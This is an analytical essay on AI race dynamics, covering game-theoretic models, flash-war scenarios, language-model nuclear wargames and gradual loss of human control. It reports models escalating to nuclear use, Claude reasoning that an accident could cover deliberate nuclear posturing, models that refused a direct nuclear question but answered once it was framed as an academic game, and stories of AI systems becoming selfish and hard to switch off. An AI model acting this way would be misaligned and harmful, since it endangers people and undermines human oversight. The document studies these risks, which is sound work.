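Stafford, Trager and Dafoe show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that better safety research can fail to remedy these problems. They model states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe.

Suppose two states each have a powerful version of a weapon, which carries a 30 per cent risk of a shared disaster, and a modest version, which carries a 5 per cent risk. Both think 30 per cent is too much, so they use the modest version. Researchers then cut the risk of the powerful version to 15 per cent. If both states find that acceptable and switch, the safety improvement has tripled the risk each of them runs. If the researchers had cut it to 2 per cent, everyone would have been better off.

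This is risk compensation, the tendency to behave less cautiously once an activity becomes safer. It can reduce or reverse the benefit of a safety advance when competitors are holding back from their riskiest technology. States that already use that technology can't respond by adopting it, so for them a safety advance is more likely to simply reduce risk.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a state that is behind tends to hold back until it has caught up if the two states are only moderately hostile or the gap is large. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the state that is behind cuts corners to try to win. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up, so keeping a very hostile rival slightly behind could be the most dangerous policy available.

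### How people play the race

The payoffs in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment created a strong temptation to choose Unsafe, even though the risk fell on the player who took it. The player who got further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. In each round, a Safe choice earned 1 unit against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe choice earned 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted nine rounds on average.

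In a nine-round race where always choosing Unsafe carries a 60 per cent risk of losing everything, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize, at a risk of under 7 per cent, and can expect about 103 units. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 27. The theory describes this trap. Participants often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent.

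In the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, by contrast, two players who always rushed could each expect about 61 units, slightly more than if both had been careful. Racing was hardly a mistake for them, so we can learn little from their behaviour about whether people can escape a race that harms everyone in it. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after registering their plans for the study.

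### What the results depend on

For competition to make developers less careful, being first has to be worth a great deal. In Polborn's model, if a small technical edge almost guarantees victory, every developer abandons restraint, however small the prize is compared with the catastrophe. Whether AGI would bring such a prize is an open question. A report from RAND, a US research organization, describes two views of an early lead. In one, rivals invest and imitate until the lead disappears, as with earlier technologies. In the other, AGI could let the leader stay ahead permanently. A company that would lose only a few months' sales by arriving late has much less reason to skip its tests. But a developer that expects permanent dominance will hurry just as much even if it is wrong.

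For competition to raise the other risks, precautions must also slow a developer down. In some markets they help it compete instead, because customers pay for safety they can see. Developers must also ignore part of the harm they might do. In Gan's model, labs count their own losses but not those of customers or bystanders. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took account of losses to the rest of society.

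### Attackers get new capabilities before defenders are ready

Grey and Segerie describe how racing worsens each of their three classes of risk. With misuse, they worry that powerful capabilities will reach people who want to do harm before developers have adequate security. Their example is the spread in 2022 and 2023 of language models that could write malware and misinformation, before robust countermeasures existed.

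The example shows that the capabilities came before the defences. It doesn't show that competition was the reason, since a company with no rivals would also have wanted to sell a popular product. Whether an earlier release gives attackers more time depends on when defenders can start work. If they can prepare in advance and will be ready by a fixed date, a release six months earlier gives attackers six more months. If they can start only once they have seen the new capability, an earlier release brings forward both the attacks and the defences, and the dangerous period doesn't get longer. Racing does more damage in the first case, which probably covers security measures a developer could have installed before release.

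### Less time to work on alignment

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make misalignment more likely by shortening the time available to solve the alignment problem and drawing money and people away from it. A race would also make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

Gan's model illustrates this with numbers for the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the rule that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they are not estimates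 of the real risk.

The model is more useful for showing why time matters. In it, safety knowledge accumulates, and a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Slower labs therefore know more about safety by the time they reach the most dangerous capabilities. Devoting more computing power to safety is a poor substitute for that time. If every lab kept racing but gave a quarter of its computing power to safety instead of a twentieth, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent.

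All this relies on Gan's assumption that safety research advances at a steady pace however advanced AI is. If researchers can learn to control a very capable system only by studying one, extra years before one exists are worth less. If they learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems.

Will Rinehart, in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), objects that competition has helped alignment, because the pressure to release new models has also given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for faults that customers notice. A chatbot that ignores instructions or insults people will lose business to one that doesn't. Competition offers much less reward for preventing failures that are rare or that mostly hurt people who never bought the product, and catastrophes are usually both. Rinehart's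 argument is a good reason not to assume that a race holds back all alignment work, but it offers little reassurance about the work needed to prevent catastrophes.

### Adoption before institutions can adapt

Grey and Segerie use automated trading to illustrate how competition raises systemic risk. Because faster traders had an advantage, firms adopted it widely before exchanges had adequate circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. This contributed to flash crashes, in which prices collapse within minutes.

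The case for blaming competition is stronger here than with malware, because a faster trading system is useful only if it is faster than someone else's. The harm was far from catastrophic, though, and exchanges could halt trading and repair their rules. The same sequence of events would be much more dangerous in a power grid or water supply, where people could die before anyone found the fault.

### Why drug makers don't race to the bottom

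Pharmaceutical companies compete to be first, and months of delay can cost them a great deal, but they seldom compete by skimping on safety. Grey and Segerie, following Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, give several reasons. A company cannot sell a drug until a regulator has approved its safety tests. If the drug hurts people, the company faces huge damages and a ruined reputation. Doctors and insurers also favour medicines with a good record. Companies still compete, but none can profit by falling below a minimum standard.

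AI developers face much weaker versions of these pressures. Most AI products need little or no official approval, liability law is undeveloped, and customers find it hard to judge how safe a model is. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested an OpenAI model before release but could not verify that the final version of its safeguards worked. OpenAI had no obligation to act on the institute's findings, whereas a drug company would have to delay its product if its regulator could not complete its checks.

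In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more optimistic lesson from other industries. They argue that races to the bottom on safety are an old problem that governments know how to deal with. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed at the expense of safety because the harm fell on workers and customers. Regulation ended those races by making the companies bear the cost of that harm. They add that Waymo, a cautious self-driving car company, has done better than more aggressive rivals such as Uber and Cruise. They leave military AI out of the argument.

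Their history is good evidence that competition doesn't have to raise risk by a fixed amount. The same rivalry can be deadly under one set of laws and fairly harmless under another, so anyone estimating the AI race's effect has to specify which laws they assume. The history is less reassuring about catastrophes. Many safety rules came only after repeated accidents had killed people, and each accident was small enough for the industry and its regulators to learn from. Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to prevent a larger one.

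## Tracing the military path from automated weapons to unintended war

Laws and lawsuits have curbed some commercial races to the bottom, but no court can hold one army liable for the risks it creates for another. Military competition also raises the possibility of a flash war, a conflict that automated systems on several sides escalate faster than people can intervene. If weapons were fast and machines had permission to retaliate, a mistake would be enough to start such a war, even if nobody wanted one.

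### A war that starts with a fault

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the path with a short story. Officers first ask AI systems to study an opponent's weapons and suggest plans. The suggestions are reliably better than the officers' own, so the systems gain influence. Then a new technology makes surprise attacks faster and stealthier, and commanders fear that an enemy could cripple them before they could respond. They reluctantly let the systems control more and more of the retaliation. They know that a malfunction could start a war, and they would prefer that every country automated less, but they don't trust their rivals to hold back.

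One day a system wrongly detects an attack and strikes back at once. The other side's systems retaliate, setting off further rounds of strikes. People struggle to find the cause because they can't see why the systems are acting this way. By the time they understand how the war started, it is over and both sides are devastated.

Competition matters most in the early part of the story. When one side speeds up, the other side's human decisions become slower by comparison, even if nobody there has changed anything. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described this pressure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization: armed forces have to go faster to keep up. Once both sides have automated their retaliation, however, the rest of the story could happen even if they had stopped racing. (Whether such a war is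 separate from misuse and misalignment depends partly on how one classifies the fault that starts it.)

The scenario also depends on both sides having automatic retaliation. If only one side had it, a false alarm could still kill many people, but the other side's commanders could investigate before responding.

MonsterMind is a partial precedent for machines that respond to attacks by themselves. A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing it to detect and block cyberattacks on American infrastructure automatically. Hendrycks and colleagues report a suggestion that it might one day also launch counterattacks without human involvement. Mistakes would then be much more serious, because a wrongful counterattack may hit a country that did nothing, while wrongly blocking harmless traffic is only a nuisance. Cyberattackers often try to hide who they are, which makes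 it easy to counterattack the wrong country.

### Ten per cent against ninety-nine

The commanders in the story understand the danger and automate anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues explain such behaviour with the example of a general who must choose between a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an AI weapon and a 99 per cent chance of losing the war without it. The overview treats the 10 per cent as a chance of human extinction and argues that a rational leader might accept it.

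Let defeat have a harm of 1 and extinction a harm of *k*. Automating then has an expected harm of 0.1*k*, and refraining has an expected harm of 0.99. Automating has the lower expected harm if *k* is below 9.9, meaning that extinction counts as less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat.

The value of *k* depends largely on whose lives the leader counts. A leader who cares only about their own people, and expects defeat to destroy them, would put *k* at about 1. A leader who gives equal weight to everyone on Earth, and expects defeat to mean losing a province, would put it in the thousands or higher.

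This comparison leaves out what the rival does. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched if both automate or neither does, but if only one automates, the other has a 99 per cent chance of defeat. Suppose also that each automated force has an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping control and causing extinction. One side's prospects are then as follows.

| | Chance of extinction | Chance of defeat without extinction | Expected cost |
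| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side automates | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Only this side automates | 10% | 0.9% | 0.1*k* + 0.009 |
| Only the rival automates | 10% | 89.1% | 0.1*k* + 0.891 |
| Both automate | 19% | 40.5% | 0.19*k* + 0.405 |

The 19 per cent is 1 − 0.9², the chance that at least one of the two forces escapes control. If both sides automate, neither has an advantage any more, but the chance of extinction nearly doubles.

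If *k* is below about 4.9, each side does better by automating, no matter what the other does. But if *k* is above 0.5, both would be better off if neither had automated, so between 0.5 and 4.9 they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Between 4.9 and 5.4, the game is a Stag Hunt. Above 5.4, each side does better by refraining, even if its rival has automated. A leader who thought extinction seven times as bad as defeat would therefore automate according to the simple comparison but not according to the fuller one.

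Both versions assume that war is certain. If a leader thinks the chance of war is only one in ten, and the weapons could also escape control in peacetime, the expected harm from refraining in the simple comparison falls to 0.099. Automating then makes sense only if *k* is below 0.99, which means extinction would have to be less bad than defeat. The leader might reply that refraining would make war more likely, because weakness invites attack.

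The overview also moves quickly from losing control of a weapon to human extinction. If one loss of control in ten led to extinction and the other nine did no harm, the simple threshold would rise from 9.9 to 99, and automating would look far more attractive. Hendrycks and colleagues chose their percentages as illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones. The argument shows that a sane leader could take an enormous gamble with other people's lives, but not how likely that is. There is some historical support for taking the possibility seriously, since John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even.

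### What armed forces delegate now

The clearest recent evidence comes from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) describes how US and Israeli forces used AI to track hundreds of thousands of moving parts, analyse possible targets and assign them for attack. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and Israel struck thousands more. Iran used AI to help track and target tankers and US helicopters. Later in the war, in a cycle that one military analysis called a "90-second war", Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before US drones circling overhead could find and destroy them.

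Ten thousand targets in 28 days is an average of one every four minutes, day and night. That pace suggests why a commander would want an AI system to propose targets, and why the people checking its output might struggle to keep up. Reviewers may have had more than four minutes for each target, since many teams can work in parallel and planners may have picked some targets long before. The total also doesn't show how many of the targets an AI system proposed.

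Formal human approval may therefore be a poor measure of human control. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. An officer who approves nearly everything on a list, with little time to examine any of it, has delegated much of the decision regardless of the rules.

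Autonomous weapons are also hard to count. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that the Pentagon is pushing AI into weapons systems while there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". According to the 2023 overview, drones operating without human oversight were probably first used in combat in Libya in 2020, and Israel used an AI-guided swarm of armed drones in 2021.

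The Chinese military's "intelligentization" programme includes drone swarms coordinated by AI and networks that combine data from units on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Singer notes that China's leaders want to use such systems to direct operations from Beijing, which is almost the opposite of letting machines act for themselves. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

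Scharre doubts that the United States and China are in an arms race in spending, because AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed him, he sees a competition over which side can adopt the technology more successfully. That competition may matter more to the risk of a flash war, because cheap software can speed up many expensive weapons.

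Most of these systems help people find and hit targets in a war people have already started. But the unintended-war scenario requires an AI system with standing authority to attack another country in response to an alarm. No government has publicly said it has given an AI system that authority.

### The people who caught the mistakes

False alarms are the best-documented step on the path. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Protocol at the time required him to treat the warning as a real attack, but he decided it was a false alarm and didn't pass it on. The cause turned out to be a rare technical malfunction.

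Hendrycks and colleagues think that a Soviet nuclear strike would probably have followed if Petrov had reported the warning, and that an AI in his place could have started a nuclear war. The first claim is hard to test, because his superiors would have had to make their own decision and might have had the same doubts. The second depends on what the AI could do. A machine that followed the protocol would have passed on the warning but couldn't have launched anything unless someone had connected it to the missiles. A more careful designer might also have made it wait for a second type of sensor to confirm the attack, which would help with the faults the designer had thought of.

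Human judgement was less reassuring on a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. The submarine was out of radio contact, and US warships were dropping small depth charges to force it to the surface. It was so hot inside that some of the crew had fainted, and nobody aboard knew whether a war had begun. Firing the submarine's nuclear torpedo required the consent of the captain and the political officer, and both agreed to fire. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it.

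So people can cause the danger as well as protect against it, and a well-designed machine might sometimes judge better than an exhausted captain. But both disasters were avoided because someone had time to doubt, and automatic retaliation removes that time, whether or not the people it replaces would have used it well.

### Fast machines in a falling market

The idea of a flash war is modelled on the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the crash to a feedback loop in which trading algorithms amplified ordinary fluctuations. They argue that if automated defences reacted to each other in the same way, a single error could set off a spiral of attacks.

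Detailed trading records complicate that account. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) examined every regular transaction that day in a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. They sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts into six groups, including high-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell very quickly. The later published version, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, also used data from the three previous days. It describes a large automated selling program run at high speed, and it reports that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell.

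The crash therefore began with an unusually large shock, so it is a poor analogy for a small error that grows into a war. The fast traders' behaviour is still worrying, because their programs could have made the fall worse just by trading as usual in an abnormal market. An automated air defence could likewise make an accidental exchange worse, without becoming more aggressive, if it treated the first minutes like any other engagement.

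A war would also be harder to reverse or halt than the crash was. Deaths can't be undone the way a fall in share prices can, and two enemy armies have no equivalent of an exchange that can stop trading for everyone at once.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't experiment on real nuclear crises, so they have tested AI models in simulated ones. Even before language models, wargames that relied heavily on computers were more likely to lead to nuclear use, according to 2021 research cited in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

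Rivera and colleagues created eight fictional nations and had one language model play all of them for 14 simulated days. The model could choose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. They tested five models in three scenarios, with ten games per model in each scenario, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. In the scenario that began without a conflict, the average score for GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat each used nuclear weapons in roughly one action in 500, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used them in about 7 per cent of its actions. All five models built up their forces during the games, although they could have disarmed.

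Those models are now very old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a longer and more elaborate game. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

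In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, or went higher. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level for threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Some of the levels above tactical use are only threats or warnings, so a game could count towards the 95 per cent without anyone having used a nuclear weapon. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the same percentage for nuclear threats.

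All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a random accident in the game escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of how people reported the experiment, takes its title from that result to show how misleading an accurate summary can be.

The accidents are the part of the experiment most relevant to a flash war. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being one to three levels more aggressive than the model intended. The model learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the more aggressive action. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and the models sometimes tried to exploit them. Claude once reasoned that if its opponent believed an accident was deliberate, the accident could provide cover for real nuclear posturing. In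 another game, Claude recognized that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. Payne set the accident rate himself, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real weapons go wrong.

The models were also bad at backing down. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but in 21 games none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

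GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost every open-ended game but won 75 per cent of those with a deadline. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. Still, the result is a good reason not to trust a model in an emergency just because it was restrained in a slower test.

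The rules may also explain much of the aggression. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so continuing to escalate was often good strategy. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against other models because of its restraint, but in a real crisis the same restraint might have saved both countries.

A more recent experiment that dropped the contest found much less support for using nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of the answers about escalation, and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent,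 depending on the model.

Both experiments included GPT-5.2, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, with no opponent to retaliate and no territory to win, so their results can't show whether a series of moderate choices would escalate.

The most worrying finding for anyone planning to rely on such advice is that it varied widely. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. The models also chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

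Even the language of a question may change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models into a contest between two fictional countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. The models faced the same history of escalation, so any difference in their choices at round ten came from the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

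### How people compare

Few experiments have directly tested whether machines are more warlike than people. Payne cites one by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave language models and national-security experts the same war game, a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. They also failed to take proper account of differences between opponents.

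Rivera and colleagues likewise note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious and to de-escalate more often than their models did. But neither they nor Payne had people play their own games. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with either, partly because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need many of them. The direct evidence that models are more aggressive than people therefore comes mainly from models two or more generations out of date.

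A model's training text could plausibly make it escalate more readily. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. Their private doubts seldom appear in training data. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different books.

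### From a game to a real chain of command

Panda and Reddie argue that games played entirely by language models provide data about language models, and very little about the people who still control nuclear weapons. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a wargame for defence attachés with an AI opponent, makes the related criticism that AI players can behave too rationally and leave out leaders' psychology, the interests of their regimes and political upheaval. A player can be both coldly rational and very aggressive, so this criticism doesn't contradict the headlines about bloodthirsty machines.

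A real system would also differ from the models in these experiments because its operators would give it their own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues say that anyone planning to use such a system should test it separately. Even a small change in how a question is presented can affect the response. Several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered once the researchers described the choice as a move in an academic game.

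The command system around the AI is the larger problem. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, no existing model or simulation can capture the complexity of a whole nuclear command system during a real crisis. An error might start in a sensor and pass through three computers and a tired officer before reaching a president, and a test of any single part of that system could easily miss it.

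The experiments also have little to do with speed. In Rivera and colleagues' game, actions took effect without delay, so missiles in effect arrived as soon as someone fired them. Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns rather than the time the models had to decide. A flash war doesn't even require a language model, since a simple rule to return fire whenever a sensor signals an attack would be enough. The experiments can test whether a certain kind of adviser tends to make a crisis worse, and how consistently. They can also expose assumptions that planners hadn't noticed. Keay recommends this use in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, to help leaders see where escalation tends to get out of control and where they can contain it.

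### Whether anything would slow the war down

Automating a missile launch does not shorten the missile's flight, and an army still needs fuel and ammunition however fast its computers work. In most wars, these physical limits leave time for someone to call the other side. Countries firing missiles at each other also gain little by responding much faster than the missiles can fly, unless they would lose the ability to respond by waiting.

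Cyberwar has no such limit, and Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI there, but cyberwar is less directly deadly. When Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015, more than 200,000 people lost electricity for several hours. A much larger attack on power and water supplies could kill a great many people, but probably over days or weeks, during which governments could try to stop the fighting.

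A fast conflict could also start a slower one, which would be more dangerous. Suppose two countries' automated cyber defences begin attacking each other, and one of them accidentally disables part of the other country's nuclear command system. The country that lost contact with some of its missiles could mistake this for preparation for a nuclear attack. People would then have to decide what to do in the middle of a crisis that machines had created before anyone understood it.

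Singer says that leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response. Boost-glide weapons, which use AI-enabled controls to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten. Defenders detect them later than ordinary long-range missiles, though they are not much faster. Under such pressure, leaders tend to seize on the first ideas proposed, and some of the most dangerous proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in its first frantic days. A war that began this way would be a hurried human mistake, because someone could still have refused to start it.

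Singer thinks governments are very unlikely to go further and let machines launch nuclear weapons. There is no data from real nuclear wars to train them on, and an enemy might fool them with false information. Leaders are also too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision they could make. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. Nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance, so armed forces have little need for the quick targeting that makes AI useful in other kinds of war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said in some form that people will stay in control of the decision.

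These are strong reasons, but they apply mainly to nuclear launch. A president who would never let a machine launch nuclear weapons might still approve an automated missile defence or a system that returns fire at sea, and a clash between two such systems could start a war. Besides speed, automation may also offer credibility. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggest that an automated nuclear threat may be more believable because people have less control over it. That could appeal to a government that fears its enemies doubt its resolve.

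Singer himself believes that AI is making nuclear war more likely in other ways, and competition is central to two of them. Leaders who think that second place in AI means permanent defeat will feel less safe as the race goes on, even if they are spending more. They will also struggle to judge how far ahead or behind they are, because nobody can count an enemy's AI capabilities the way they can count warships. Before the First World War, many leaders wrongly believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, which helped hurry them into war. Singer sees a similar belief today that AI gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. A government that started a war because of that belief would be doing so deliberately, though it might badly misjudge the war it was starting.

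There has never been a flash war, so no one can estimate its probability from past cases. The lack of cases is weak reassurance, since armed forces have only recently begun to use fast AI systems against each other. The war with Iran is a limited test. Both sides used AI, and parts of the fighting moved very fast for months, yet Singer finds no link between the use of AI and the decision to go to war. However, the two countries were already fighting, and people still decided when to widen the war. A harder test would be a tense peace between two well-matched powers whose automated defences could fire without human approval.

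## Tracing the corporate path from automated jobs to lost control

The corporate path to catastrophe could take decades, unlike a flash war, which might last minutes. Afterwards, it might be impossible to say when the disaster happened. The process begins when a company uses AI to cut costs or work faster, and its rivals do the same to keep up. Work then moves faster than people can check it, so they check less. Over time they lose the skills and institutions they would need to do the work themselves, until going back would require more than anyone is willing to give.

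Researchers have seen the beginning of this path in some workplaces. The rest is prediction, and how seriously to take it depends on whether there is good reason to think that an economy that has always needed people could stop serving them.

### Two stories of a runaway economy

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the path in a short story called "Autonomous Economy". People first let AI draft their emails. When it does this well, they give it more jobs and supervise it less. Companies automate whole departments because AI does better work than their staff for less money, and competitors feel they have to follow. As AI systems take over more decisions, they deal more with each other. Business speeds up until people can't follow it, and the easiest remedy is to hand over still more decisions.

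By then people have little reason to learn anything, and they eventually forget how to run the economy. Some also come to believe that AI systems deserve rights, which makes the systems harder to switch off. The story ends badly because the systems have become selfish, partly through companies copying whichever ones performed best.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a more detailed story about a "Production Web." Software firms sell a tool that advises managers and soon replaces most of them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade mainly with each other until they need nothing from anyone else.

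The companies also sell people a wealth of cheap goods, so nobody can show in court that they have done any harm. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time people decide to stop them, society depends on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are well defended. The companies carry on until they have used up or ruined the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

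Critch then changes who does what, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

Critch argues that competition to produce more pushes events in one direction, whoever takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. If he is right, reforming or closing one company would achieve little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the same test to recognize a structural risk.

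The stories all end the same way, but this doesn't show that the ending is likely, because Critch wrote every version and in all of them governments fail to keep up. He also says little about the strangest step, in which companies that were selling people cheap food start to destroy the land that grows it.

### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue for that step in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People influence the economy, the state and culture deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying, because all three need people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is a large part of why institutions stay useful to people, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. AI would weaken the need by filling those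 roles better or more cheaply.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. Companies make money by supplying what people want to buy with their wages. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink and people have less influence over what the economy produces.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of a growing economy, most of which is devoted to activities like building computers for AI. In the severe outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities. Such bidding would explain how Critch's companies could take the farmland without any attack.

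But the companies would still have human owners with their own wants. If the owners kept control, AI would concentrate power among fewer people, which might be very bad but is different from people as a whole losing control. For that to happen, the owners must also hand their decisions to AI, or find that the work has become too fast and complicated to oversee. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen, so their argument depends heavily on whether human oversight lasts.

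Governments also need people, because they rely on taxes from their citizens' work. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would have even less reason to listen. Rivalry between countries could push governments this way, because a state that kept people in its army and civil service might become weaker than one that replaced them with AI.

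Oil states are useful evidence, but they don't all support the argument. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it was already one when it found the oil. Established democracies might likewise keep listening to citizens whose work they no longer needed. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its ministries and serve in its army, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that could manage without its people.

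The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues describe beliefs and customs as spreading from person to person. A belief that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the damage it can do. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to each other, a harmful idea could survive without healthy human followers. AI systems already write songs and stories and act as companions, but people are still the main audience for almost all of this.

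### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three can undermine each other as easily as they can keep each other in check. Voters can demand a remedy if the economy stops serving people, and citizens can protest if the government stops listening. But tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Companies that profited from replacing people with AI could do the same, and each success would bring them more money to spend on further influence.

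Remedies could also move the weakness somewhere else. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. This would protect people from lost wages, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the government also protects them from AI propaganda, it gains power over what they read and believe. Giving citizens more direct control over the government would help with both problems, but it would make the state more vulnerable to anyone who could manipulate the citizens.

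Kulveit and colleagues show that these checks can fail, but not that they will. The tobacco companies eventually lost much of their influence. Governments taxed and restricted cigarettes, attitudes changed, and smoking fell sharply in many countries.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader version of this objection. Stories of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. History suggests instead that people who expect to lose their livelihoods will organize, and that others will organize against them. Jedlička argues that the future could therefore unfold in many more ways than these stories allow.

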